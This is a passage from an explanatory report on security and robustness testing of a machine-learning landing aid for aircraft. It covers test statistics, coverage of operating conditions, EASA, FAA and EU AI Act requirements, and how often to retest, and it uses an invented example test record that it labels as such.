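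The landing aid's testers should therefore record how large a false offset becomes, how long it lasts, how far the aircraft is from the runway, and whether the display goes blank. They also need to know where the aircraft touches down when real crews follow the false guidance.

### Independent testers and a fixed pass criterion

Developers tend to test what they have already thought about. If they left snow out of the training images because they assumed nobody would land in it, they may leave it out of the tests for the same reason. The 13 defences of 2020 illustrate the value of outside testers, but those testers also had the source code. An independent team that has only a product brochure and cannot inspect the system's internals may find less than the developer's own staff would.

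Testers also need current skills. The National Academies recommend a well-resourced team with up-to-date knowledge of attacks. Butcher writes that penetration tests may not provide enough assurance by themselves if they rely on an outdated set of known vulnerabilities.

The team and the developer should agree on a pass criterion before the first run. If they never set a limit on the false offset and the worst result is 6.2 metres, the developer can argue that 7 metres would have been tolerable. If they had written down a limit of 5 metres, the developer would have to explain why that limit was wrong.

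The plan should also specify when to stop testing. For fuzzing, Butcher recommends written criteria for starting and stopping each campaign. The stopping rule depends on how many tests the equipment can run per second, how complex the inputs are and how much assurance the protection needs. Without such a rule, a team can stop after a weekend without failures and report that the equipment passed.

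Finally, another team needs enough detail to repeat the test, including the exact files, settings, random seeds, attack code and failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues could find the mistakes in earlier tests because the designers of all 13 defences supplied their source code. If these details are too sensitive to share widely, airlines can receive a shorter version that still states the threat model and what the test left out.

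### The statistics of clean runs

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains possible at this 95% confidence level is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the formula, then uses the resulting maximum failure rate for an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries.

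| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Even an attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Those tries might take a few minutes on a test bench, or just over three days under the approach to a runway with 300 landings a day, at one try per landing. If the attacker left the same pattern in place, the tries would not be independent and the 63% figure would not apply.

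One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested relied on random numbers and misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could simply submit the same image until it was misclassified.

The formula also limits what testing can establish about the rarest failures. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion flight hours, a developer would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log them. Simulation is faster, but the claim then also depends on how well the simulator matches the aircraft.

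These calculations assume that the team reports every run. A component with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs without a failure. A developer who runs five such batches and reports only the best has a more than 20% chance of reporting a clean one. After a repair, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different component.

They also assume that the runs are independent. A team might make 3,000 runs by changing the brightness of 30 recorded approaches in 100 ways. If brightness hardly matters, the team has learned little more than it would have from 30 runs, and the highest failure rate still possible is closer to 10% than 0.1%.

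Even 3,000 independent runs with random inputs can miss a weakness that an attacker, who chooses the inputs, could exploit. Suppose a white board beside the runway misleads the network only in one of 10,000 possible positions. A test that places the board at random has a 74% chance of missing that position in 3,000 runs. An attacker who finds it, perhaps by using a second-hand unit, can use it on every approach and raise the failure rate to 100%. The 3,000 clean runs accurately reflect the low failure rate under random placement, but that rate doesn't apply to an attack.

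### Covering the operational design domain

A team can also run many tests and still miss part of the operational design domain. Vidot and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid for a landing aid. Nobody can list every way a runway may look in every kind of weather and light, so developers rely on millions of images and must then show that those images represent the domain.

One way to check a test's coverage is to divide the operating domain into combinations of conditions. Suppose the developer of a landing aid uses four bands of visibility, six positions of the sun, dry and wet surfaces, and three runway widths, which makes 144 combinations. If 3,000 runs are spread evenly and none fails, each combination gets about 21. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1% for the whole set but 13% for any one combination. The bound for each combination matters for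 security because an attacker can wait for the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail.

Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% for every combination of conditions would take 432,000 runs. A smaller first step is to cover every pair of conditions, such as low sun with a wet surface, which needs only 24 well-chosen landing approaches. These could miss a fault that appears only when low sun, a wet surface and a narrow runway coincide.

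Coverage can conflict with realism. If 1% of landings take place in low sun on a wet runway, a realistic set of 3,000 images contains about 30 such images, which is too few to study. If the developer adds 300 more, the set no longer gives a fair estimate of the ordinary error rate. MLEAP describes this as a necessary trade-off, because rare cases need extra weight for a model to learn them. For testing, the developer can keep two sets, one for estimating the ordinary error rate and one for finding weak spots.

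Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools they tried could isolate even some of these factors, so the results still needed expert analysis. A high coverage score from such a tool is therefore weak evidence unless the developer can explain what the score measures. Listing conditions also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of, such as a strip of fresh tarmac that looks like a runway edge.

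### What MLEAP found about robustness

MLEAP tested its methods on aircraft damage detection, speech recognition for air traffic control, and ACAS Xu. EASA used the first findings in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning.

The main finding on robustness is that testers can mostly verify it only locally, in a small region around a particular input. For the landing aid, a team might establish that no change of up to 2 shades per pixel moves the corners in one approach image by more than 5 pixels. That result covers a vast number of altered images, but not the next image, taken 50 metres closer. Galibert and colleagues make an exception for some models with few inputs, and still consider local checks useful if the developer defines the property carefully.

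They compared three families of methods.

| Method | What testers do | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure performance on a large, chosen set of inputs | Stability, bias and unusual cases | Nobody can sample all possible inputs |
| Formal | Prove a property mathematically | Stability, and which states the system can reach | Large models are difficult, and proofs often cover only a small region |
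| Empirical | Hold field trials or ask experts to judge outputs | Behaviour in a realistic setting | Less confidence, so perhaps only for less critical uses |

Galibert and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests, formal proofs and trials with people, since each covers a gap in the others. The landing aid's developer might use a statistical test to find the sun angles at which the error grows fastest, try to prove limits on the error around a few images taken at those angles, and then fly the same approaches with a crew.

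MLEAP also examined generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's error on new data can differ from its measured error. Vidot and colleagues give the general form:

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the true error, r̂ is the measured error, ε is the largest expected gap between them, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. If r̂ is 2%, an ε of 1 percentage point would be useful, but an ε of 60 points would not. MLEAP obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size, but its results for deep networks were inconclusive. Even a tight bound, like other estimates from ordinary data, would not cover images an attacker has chosen.

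### Can failed attacks justify confidence?

Some researchers hold that testing can only find flaws. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while proofs give a lower one. If an attack fools a damage detector on 30 of 100 photographs and a proof covers another 40, the detector is robust on at least 40 and at most 70. The attack failed on the remaining 30, but a stronger one might succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that reviewers should assume a defence does not work until its designers show otherwise.

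In aviation security, ED-203A offers refutation as an alternative to exhaustive testing and accepts it as evidence that testers have ruled out unwanted behaviour to "an acceptable level of confidence". No complex system could pass if certainty were required, because nobody can test or prove everything about one.

Resolving the disagreement depends on how likely the test was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose an engineer starts with a 50% belief that the landing aid has a serious weakness of the kind under test, and a search finds nothing. If the search detects 95% of such weaknesses, Bayes' rule says the engineer's belief should fall to 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5), or about 5%. If it detects only 4% of them, like the faulty attack on the unfrozen network, the belief should fall only to about 49%.

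The starting belief matters too. Since all 13 defences were broken in 2020, a sceptic might start with a 90% chance of a serious weakness. If the better search found nothing, that estimate would drop to 31%. A second search that found nothing would lower it further, but only if it used a different method or team, because repeating the same search would mostly miss the same weaknesses.

Failed attacks can justify confidence in a system, but only in proportion to the test's proven ability to find weaknesses. The best available measure of that ability is whether the test finds a weakness planted on purpose, though real weaknesses may be harder to find. The confidence also applies only to the attacks in the threat model. It could be enough for an aid that advises two pilots who have other instruments, but it could not support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

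### A test record for the landing aid

The record below is an illustration. The product, the test and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can someone on public land beneath the approach make the aid mislead the crew or blank its display? |
| Threat model | The attacker knows the network and all its checks, and can lay flat patterns of up to 10 by 10 metres outside the airport fence. The attacker cannot reach the aircraft or falsify satellite signals. |
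| Configuration | Production unit and camera, release 4.2 of the network with a matching file hash, all checks switched on |
| Conditions | 24 approaches covering every pair of visibility, sun position, surface and runway width |
| Testers | Three people from an outside company with full source code. The developer may comment on findings but not remove them. |
| Pass criteria, agreed before the first run | No false offset above 5 metres that lasts 3 seconds or more. No blanking for more than 2 seconds in the last 2 kilometres. |
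| Stopping rule | 10 searches for each of the 24 approaches, and 3,000 random approaches without an attack |
| Planted weaknesses | The search found 19 of 20. Random patterns found 3 of 20. The plan required at least 18. |
| Result without an attack | No failures in 3,000 runs, so a failure rate of up to 0.1% remains possible on ordinary approaches |
| Result under attack: false offset | **Pass.** The largest lasting offset was 3.1 metres. |
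| Result under attack: blanking | **Fail.** 17 of 240 patterns blanked the display for more than 2 seconds. |
| Effect on the aircraft | Six crews flew the five most harmful patterns in a simulator. The furthest touchdown was 4 metres from the centreline. Four crews abandoned at least one approach after the display blanked. |
| Not tested | Upright boards, moving objects, false satellite signals, poisoned training data |
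| Repeatability | Patterns, random seeds, attack code and logs are in controlled storage. A second engineer reproduced all 17 cases of blanking. |
| Decision | The developer must correct the blanking and repeat the whole test with the same criteria. |

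## What must be shown to aviation regulators?

The landing aid's developer would include the test record in its application to an aviation authority for approval. The authority would expect evidence that the aid withstands attacks, but EASA's guidance does not specify how strong those attacks should be or how many may succeed. The developer therefore has to propose its own limits, such as the 5 metres and 3 seconds in the test record, and persuade the authority that they are reasonable.

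Regulatory texts differ in legal force. Rules are binding. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is a method that an authority has agreed to accept for meeting a rule, although an applicant may propose another. Proposals and discussion papers are not binding, but they indicate what the authority may require next.

### Rules that already apply in Europe

In 2020 EASA added information security to its certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft. The specifications bind a manufacturer once EASA includes them in a product's requirements. AMC 20-42, from the same year, describes an accepted way to meet them and relies on ED-202A and ED-203A, the standards that cover refutation.

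Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, the March 2024 guidance on machine learning, applies AMC 20-42 to airborne systems with AI components. The manufacturer identifies the security risks, reduces them to an acceptable level and verifies that its protections work. EASA expects this verification to combine analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews. For other areas, such as air traffic control, it suggests applying the principles of AMC 20-42 until it writes a dedicated text.

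While AMC 20-42 concerns the product, a set of rules called Part-IS concerns the organisations that build, operate and maintain it. Part-IS consists of two binding regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 covers companies that design and produce aircraft and their equipment, among others. Regulation 2023/203 covers organisations including airlines, maintenance companies and air navigation service providers. According to EASA, the first began to apply on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026.

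*Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, explains that Part-IS requires an information security management system. This is a standing arrangement for finding and controlling security risks, with named people responsible for it. EASA issued the first accepted methods of complying with Regulation 2022/1645 in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex (Part-IS.D.OR)* (2023). It amended the material for both Part-IS regulations in July 2025 through *Executive Director Decision 2025/014/R* (2025).

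To get the landing aid approved, the developer has to show that it rejects any network file without a valid signature. Part-IS also requires the developer to protect the computer that signs those files, because an attacker who controls that computer can give a malicious file a valid signature.

Training data is harder to fit into this scheme. A company that labels runway corners in photographs may hold no aviation approval, in which case Part-IS does not apply to it directly. The developer then has to treat that company as one of its own risks and check the labels it delivers.

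### EASA's objectives for AI components

Issue 02 contains the most specific published guidance on security evidence for AI components in aviation. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. EASA can still apply it to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and an applicant will handle an unusual matter.

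Three of the objectives deal with information security:

- **IS-01:** The applicant identifies security risks that affect safety, including threats that arise from the use of machine learning. EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks.
- **IS-02:** The applicant documents how it will reduce those risks. EASA points to a list of protections that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in December 2021.
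- **IS-03:** The applicant verifies that the protections reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

A separate objective, LM-13, requires the applicant to verify that the trained network is robust in adverse conditions. EASA wants the tests to include "adversarial" cases, which the applicant does not derive from the requirements but may still disrupt the component. Snow and fog belong to a different group because the developer can list them in the operational design domain.

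EASA suggests that applicants could use formal methods to find these cases, then add them to the training data and retrain the network. The final test then needs new cases. Otherwise, the network might pass because it has learned those images but still be misled by a new pattern.

LM-13 applies to the trained network, before the developer converts it into the form that runs on the aircraft. A later objective, IMP-10, covers the robustness of the converted network. For it, EASA suggests testing edge cases and inputs outside the operational design domain, but does not mention adversarial cases.

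Other objectives partly close this gap. The applicant must show that conversion has not harmed the network's defined properties, and assess any differences between the training computer and the equipment used for final verification. But suppose the landing aid's developer defines only one property, that the corners move by less than a pixel on ordinary images. The converted network could meet that condition and still react differently to a painted pattern. The developer should therefore repeat at least the most harmful attacks on the production unit, although LM-13 does not require this.

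An applicant also cannot use other safeguards to make up for missing security evidence. EASA allows extra risk mitigation where an applicant can only partly explain a network or verify its training, but not for the information security objectives. The developer can account in its risk assessment for the two pilots, who may reduce the harm from a false offset, but it still has to meet IS-01 to IS-03.

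### The limit on critical uses

EASA will initially refuse applications in which the AI component includes items at design assurance level A or B. For air traffic services, it excludes the two highest software assurance levels. It excludes these levels because experience is still limited and accepted methods do not yet exist for some of the most difficult objectives.

The limit is tighter for unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in data without being given the correct answers. EASA will initially accept it only at level D. An airline or manufacturer that wanted to use such a network to flag unusual sensor readings in flight would have to show that a failure of the network would have only a minor effect.

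Developers cannot use redundancy to avoid these limits. In conventional systems, a manufacturer can sometimes develop two independent items to a lower level than the function they serve. EASA does not allow this reduction within AI components for now, so two level C networks could not together provide a level B function.

The landing aid is level C, so it falls within the limit. But the limit is based on how much harm a failure could do, not how easily an attacker could cause one. Anyone with access to a field beneath the approach can put something in front of the landing aid's camera, while a level B component deep inside an engine may be almost impossible to reach. Refusing levels A and B therefore caps the damage from a successful attack but doesn't make an attack on a level C system less likely.

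### What EASA has proposed since

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act that should also enable the use of AI in other areas of aviation later.

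The proposal is part of a larger programme set out in EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The programme starts with a general framework and its accepted methods, then adapts the rules for each area of aviation. EASA plans to amend 17 sets of rules, including those on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, as well as Part-IS. The work builds on Issue 02, so the landing aid's developer has good reason to treat objectives IS-01 to IS-03 as a preview of future requirements.

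In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and would bar safety-related systems from learning during operations. Developers would instead retrain a network offline and release it through a controlled change process. This would prevent an attacker from altering a network in flight by repeatedly showing it misleading scenes, but those scenes could still end up in the images the developer collects for the next version.

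The same article contains little about attack testing. A team at CAE, a maker of flight simulators, explained that applicants would have to assess ordinary failures and new hazards specific to AI. EASA's examples of the problems it wants to address include unintended behaviour, uncertain results and data from outside the intended operational domain, but not deliberate attacks. Their absence is poor evidence that EASA has left attacks out, because these are only examples and the part of the AI Act to which the proposal responds includes cybersecurity.

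EASA told Halldale that the second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency planned to publish it in 2026. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026 included NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal, which suggests but does not prove that it had not yet been published.

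Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper came out on 3 June 2026, with comments invited until 12 August. Its main additions are reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from written rules and facts) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Each gives testers something new to attack. An attacker might alter the simulator in which a reinforcement-learning system trains, or change one fact in a symbolic system's knowledge base. At Level 3, there may be no pilot able to notice the effects of an attack.

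mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two other points that matter for security. Applicants would always have to carry out the security assessment in full, whatever the system's criticality. But a system that demonstrably made operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within limits. If this summary is right, the landing aid might move from level C to level D and still need a full security assessment. That would be a sensible safeguard, because fewer accidents on ordinary approaches do not show that a system resists attacks.

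### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. The article covers poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

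These requirements reach certified aviation products through Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety. Article 108 of the AI Act amends that regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components. NPA 2025-07 is part of EASA's work on those rules.

The landing aid's developer would therefore apply to EASA under aviation law, without going through the AI Act's approval procedure. Article 15 would affect the aid only through the resulting aviation rules. The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission and EASA some room to adapt the requirements, for example by using aviation's existing safety assessment.

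Article 15 does not explain how to test a system, so European standards bodies are writing a standard to support it. National standards bodies are reviewing the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282). The draft carries a warning that it may change and should not yet be called a European Standard.

For each of the five threats listed in Article 15, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information and exploitation of the model, as well as exercises that combine several attacks. For adversarial tests, it has separate sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows.

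That structure would suit the landing aid's test plan, but the definitions need care. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change from what the system would normally expect, and EASA also describes evasion attacks in terms of small perturbations. A large orange tarpaulin beside the runway may not count as a small change. The draft's definition of "model evasion" is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A developer that tested only faint changes to pixels could satisfy the narrow definition and miss the tarpaulin, which is the more practical attack.

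The draft is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protection works, but its section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two other short sections and the start of the next chapter. This leaves little room for pass marks suited to systems as different as a landing aid and a recruitment tool. Under the draft, providers may also use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify those measures in their technical documentation.

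### The United States and the joint standard

The FAA has long handled aircraft information security through special conditions, which are extra binding requirements for one aircraft design with features that existing regulations do not cover. The Boeing 787, for example, received special conditions in 2008 because its networks connected systems that earlier airliners kept apart.

On 21 August 2024 the FAA proposed general rules to replace this case-by-case approach for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the security risks from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction and reduce them as far as safety requires. The FAA expected the rules to make certification cheaper and faster while keeping the level of safety that special conditions already provided. Special conditions remain the legal basis for any new design until a final rule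 takes effect.

Like the European standards, the proposal concerns electronic interference. It would clearly cover a false network file or a hacked maintenance laptop, but, as with those standards, it is unclear whether it would cover patterns painted on the ground beneath an approach path.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and imposes no duties on applicants. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in use, because the two need different safety evidence. The landing aid belongs to the first group. The FAA also wants to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, which resembles EASA's initial limit on criticality.

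Europe and the United States may eventually share a method for developing AI components. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, has been writing a standard that will be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. In March 2024 EASA described it as still in progress. Each authority would have to recognise the published standard before it became an accepted means of compliance.

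EUROCAE and RTCA run a separate committee for the aviation security standards. EASA named the work of both committees as a possible source of future accepted methods. The landing aid's developer should therefore expect to combine the AI standard with ED-202A and ED-203A, and should not assume the AI standard will supply a complete set of attack tests.

### The landing aid's application

If the developer applied to EASA today, it might send most of its security evidence with the product application. The evidence on its management system would fall under the separate oversight of the organisation.

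| Evidence | Basis | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Security risk assessment of the unit, camera, file loaders and connections | Certification specifications and AMC 20-42 | Which attackers to consider |
| List of possible attacks on the network and its data | IS-01 | The attacker's knowledge, access and budget |
| Protections, with the reasons for choosing them | IS-02 | Which protections suit a network that outputs positions |
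| Tests of those protections | IS-03 | The test method and what counts as acceptable |
| Adversarial test cases | LM-13 | How many cases, how large a change and which search method |
| Comparison of the trained and installed networks | IMP-06 and IMP-07 | How much difference to tolerate and which attacks to repeat |
| Coverage of the operational design domain | LM-16 | How finely to divide each condition |
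| Versions of all data, networks and tools | CM-01 | How to store them securely |
| Information security management system | Part-IS | How to control suppliers without an aviation approval |

EASA is more precise about ordinary coverage than about attacks. Under LM-16, the applicant must evaluate the network's performance for every pair of operating conditions. The 24 approaches in the test record would meet this requirement for the bands the developer chose. Four visibility bands might be too few, but EASA does not specify how many are needed.

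Leaving out the attack strength has a larger effect. Suppose one developer changes each pixel by at most 1 of its 256 shades, runs ten steps of a gradient search on 200 images and finds no failures. Another assumes an attacker who knows every check in the aid and can use patterns of up to 10 by 10 metres, and finds that 17 of 240 patterns blank the display. Both could submit their results under LM-13. A reader who compared only the numbers of failures would prefer the first product, although it was tested against a much weaker attack.

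The pass mark is also harder to set for attacks than for accidental failures. For accidental failures, the applicant under EASA's safety guidance converts the network's error rate into a probability of failure, adds a margin for unseen data, and accounts for any later processing that removes errors. The applicant can then compare the result with the failure rate that aviation allows for that level of harm.

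A similar calculation doesn't work for the 17 successful patterns, 7% of those tested, because the test doesn't measure how often people would try such an attack. If someone laid out patterns like those tested on one approach in 1,000, the display would go blank on about 7 approaches in 100,000. At one approach in a million, it would go blank on about 7 in 100 million. The developer and EASA therefore have to agree on how much resistance is enough against the attackers in the threat model.

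### Why regulators leave the method open

EASA points out that researchers are still studying the security of machine learning and that no commonly recognised measures have proved effective in all cases. It therefore wants systems that fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. For the landing aid, this would mean blanking the display promptly instead of showing a false offset, and giving the pilots enough time to continue without the aid.

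A named method can also be a poor fit or become outdated. Both problems affect STRIP, EASA's example of a check for poisoning. If EASA had required it, the landing aid's developer would have had to run a test that revealed little about its product.

EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. Testing all AI components at the same attack strength would be excessive for a tool that sorts old flight recordings and might be too weak for one that guides an approach.

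Applicants can reasonably object that this freedom makes the work hard to plan. ED-203A already leaves open how much refutation is enough, and a learned network makes the problem worse because testers can always try another pattern. A small company cannot budget for a test with no defined end, and it may learn late in the project that the authority wanted a stronger attack.

Developers may also dispute which attacks a test should include. An applicant could leave painted patterns out of its threat model, citing Gariel and colleagues' doubts about attacks on airborne cameras. Before accepting this omission for a landing aid, an authority should ask for calculations or measurements from the approach path.

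Pilots worry more about rules that are too lenient. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities must certify AI systems to the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" AI, whose decisions nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for safety systems. If applied strictly, that position could exclude many neural networks, including the one in the landing aid, however well they performed in attack tests.

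The objection about planning is persuasive, but an authority could answer it without setting a universal pass mark. It could let applicants choose their method and still require them to report, with every result, what the attacker could do, how hard the testers searched and how many planted weaknesses they found. The authority would then be able to see that the test of 1-shade changes was weak.

EASA encourages early technical exchanges between authorities and applicants to avoid surprises late in certification. The landing aid's developer could use them to discuss its threat model, attack strength and pass criteria before it pays for any tests. Because these exchanges are not binding, the developer should then ask EASA to record the agreed limits in a certification review item.

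## How often should tests be repeated?

The limits in a certification review item apply to the tests that the landing aid must pass before approval. Airlines may then fly it for 20 years while attackers study it and researchers publish new attacks. No aviation rule appears to set an interval for repeating attack tests on an AI component after approval. Under the existing texts, manufacturers and airlines are expected to watch for changes, and mostly decide for themselves when a change justifies a test.

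### What the texts require after approval

Lomas explains that ED-204A (DO-355A) is the security standard for equipment already in service. Under this standard, the manufacturer should give the airline the security assumptions behind the approval. For the landing aid, one assumption might be that mechanics lock away the laptop that loads its files. The Aerospace Industries Association accepts that airlines and manufacturers have to review such assumptions and their risk assessments, but argues that these reviews do not automatically create a need for testing. That reading is in its members' interest, but it is also consistent with the standard's warning against invasive tests on delivered aircraft.

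Part-IS also requires an organisation to review and update its risk assessment when its systems, its links with other organisations or its knowledge of threats change, and when it learns something from an incident. The organisation decides whether a review leads to an attack test. Many organisations are still setting up these review processes. According to Jones Day, EASA's guidance gives them 18 months from 22 February 2026, until August 2027, to comply fully.

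Two objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance come closest to setting a schedule for repeat tests. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record in service to spot declining performance and check that its design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, it defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The landing aid's developer could record the difference between the aid's sideways offset and the satellite position on every approach. If that difference was typically 2 metres at approval, the developer might set a threshold of 3 metres for the monthly average and investigate whenever it goes higher.

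Such a metric can miss an attack. If one approach in 5,000 had a difference of 12 metres, the average would rise by only 2 millimetres. The developer should therefore also track the largest differences and how long each lasted. EASA wants applicants to protect the integrity of the recorded data. Without that protection, an attacker might delete that one approach from the records.

For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. These are periodic checks that a manufacturer proposes during certification to find failures the crew would not notice, such as a dead backup pump. EASA suggests this approach for checking design assumptions and does not extend it to attack tests. But an undiscovered weakness in a network is similarly hidden, so running attack tests at a fixed interval would fit existing aviation practice.

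In the United States, GAO found in 2020 that the FAA did not require periodic testing of avionics as a preventive measure, and it tried to change that. All the airline representatives GAO interviewed supported such testing, according to HSToday, and one airline had formed a group with four others to work out how to do it safely. When the FAA objected, GAO clarified its recommendation. In the final wording, GAO asks the FAA to review its procedures for monitoring the fleet and consider revising them, including by developing ways to test safely.

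GAO now lists this recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", although the FAA did not introduce periodic testing. In November 2023 the FAA replied that it had reviewed its procedures, considered its controls sufficient and still objected to independent tests on aircraft in service. GAO accepted that this review met the intent of the recommendation. GAO also closed a recommendation about new aircraft designs after the FAA issued guidance that includes the need for test plans. American policy has therefore become firmer about testing before approval, but not about repeating the tests later.

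New rules could change this in the United States and Europe. The FAA's August 2024 proposal includes security requirements for continued airworthiness, but GAO still described it as a proposal in July 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first AI proposal, according to AVweb.

### Fixed intervals on the ground and in banking

The FAA's handbook for its own ground systems requires a full security assessment before a system enters service, a partial one every year and a full one every three years. GAO found that only one of the eight systems it checked had a current assessment. Two systems were in use but had never received an initial authorisation. Four had missed their annual assessment, and another had missed both the annual and the three-yearly one since at least the 2022 financial year.

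These assessments examine a system's security controls and do not necessarily include an attack. As of September 2024, the FAA had also run penetration tests on 21 high-value systems at its Cybersecurity Test Facility.

Exceptions can also stay in place past their end dates. In March 2025 the FAA accepted the risk of leaving certain controls out of some systems for one year. A year later it gave GAO the memo recording that decision, but no evidence that anyone had reviewed it on time. The landing aid's developer could avoid this by giving every accepted vulnerability in its dossier an expiry date, after which it has to fix the flaw or justify the decision again.

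The EU has stricter rules for financial companies. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year. At least every three years, companies that the authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which a team imitates real attackers against live systems. The authorities can change how often an individual company must undergo this test.

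Airlines could not copy this directly, because testing live systems would mean attacking an aircraft carrying passengers. Banks can also usually fix software much faster than avionics manufacturers can. But both schemes combine frequent, narrow checks with a broader one every three years, and that combination would work for an AI component on a test bench.

### Why protection may weaken faster

EASA warns that the initial protection of an AI application "may degrade more rapidly" than that of a standard aviation technology. EASA bases this judgement on the lack of proven protections and does not give a rate. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, which supports the warning, although those defences were research prototypes and not certified products.

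Given the same image, the network in the landing aid will mark the same corners 20 years from now. But its protection can weaken in four ways, and each needs a different response.

A new attack method can make retesting necessary even if the aid has not changed. For example, someone may publish a better way to design attack patterns for shallow viewing angles. The aid's service data will look normal until an attacker uses the method, so monitoring cannot replace testing here. The developer has to follow the research and try new methods on its existing product.

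**Changed data.** Airports repaint markings and install new lights, and camera windows get scratched. The images then differ from those used in training, which can make an attack easier. If a scratched window already shifts the offset by 2 metres, an attacker needs to add only 3 metres to reach the 5-metre limit in the test record. The data recorded under SA-02 should reveal such changes.

**Changed models.** A retrained network may resist the patterns that fooled the old one but fail on others. EASA's plan to bar continuous learning in safety-related systems would let developers know the date of every change in advance and test before it takes effect.

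Tests may need to be repeated when the aid's surroundings change, even if the network and its images stay the same. If an airline replaces the locked laptop with a tablet that connects to airport Wi-Fi, attackers gain a new route. Pilots lose an instrument they could use to notice a false offset if the airline starts using the aid at small airports without instrument landing signals. The Aerospace Industries Association also recommends reconsidering security risks after a modification that needs a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a major change to an existing aircraft design.

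### How long a flaw stays undiscovered

A simple calculation shows what an interval achieves. Suppose tests take place every T months, and each test finds a particular flaw with probability d. If the flaw is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, it waits T/2 months on average for the next one. The average number of tests needed to find it is 1/d, so there are 1/d − 1 further waits of T months each. The mean time to discovery is:

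T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The flaw then remains in service until the developer repairs it. The table adds 12 months for the repair, in line with Hickey's estimate that changing one line of avionics code takes a year.

| Months between tests | Chance that a test finds the flaw | Mean months to discovery | Mean months to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 50% | 54 | 66 |
| 12 | 50% | 18 | 30 |
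| 12 | 90% | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 | 16.5 |

Improving a test can shorten the time to discovery as much as running it more often. A yearly test with an 80% chance of finding a flaw finds it after 9 months on average, the same as a twice-yearly test with a 50% chance. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts the time to discovery by three-quarters, but the total time until the flaw is fixed by less than half, because the repair takes as long as before.

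The formula assumes that tests take no time, that nobody finds the flaw in another way, and that each test has the same independent chance of finding it. It also assumes that flaws appear at random times. But when the release test misses a flaw in a new release, the next test is always a full interval away. The mean time to find the flaw is then T/d, or 24 months for yearly tests with a 50% chance of finding it.

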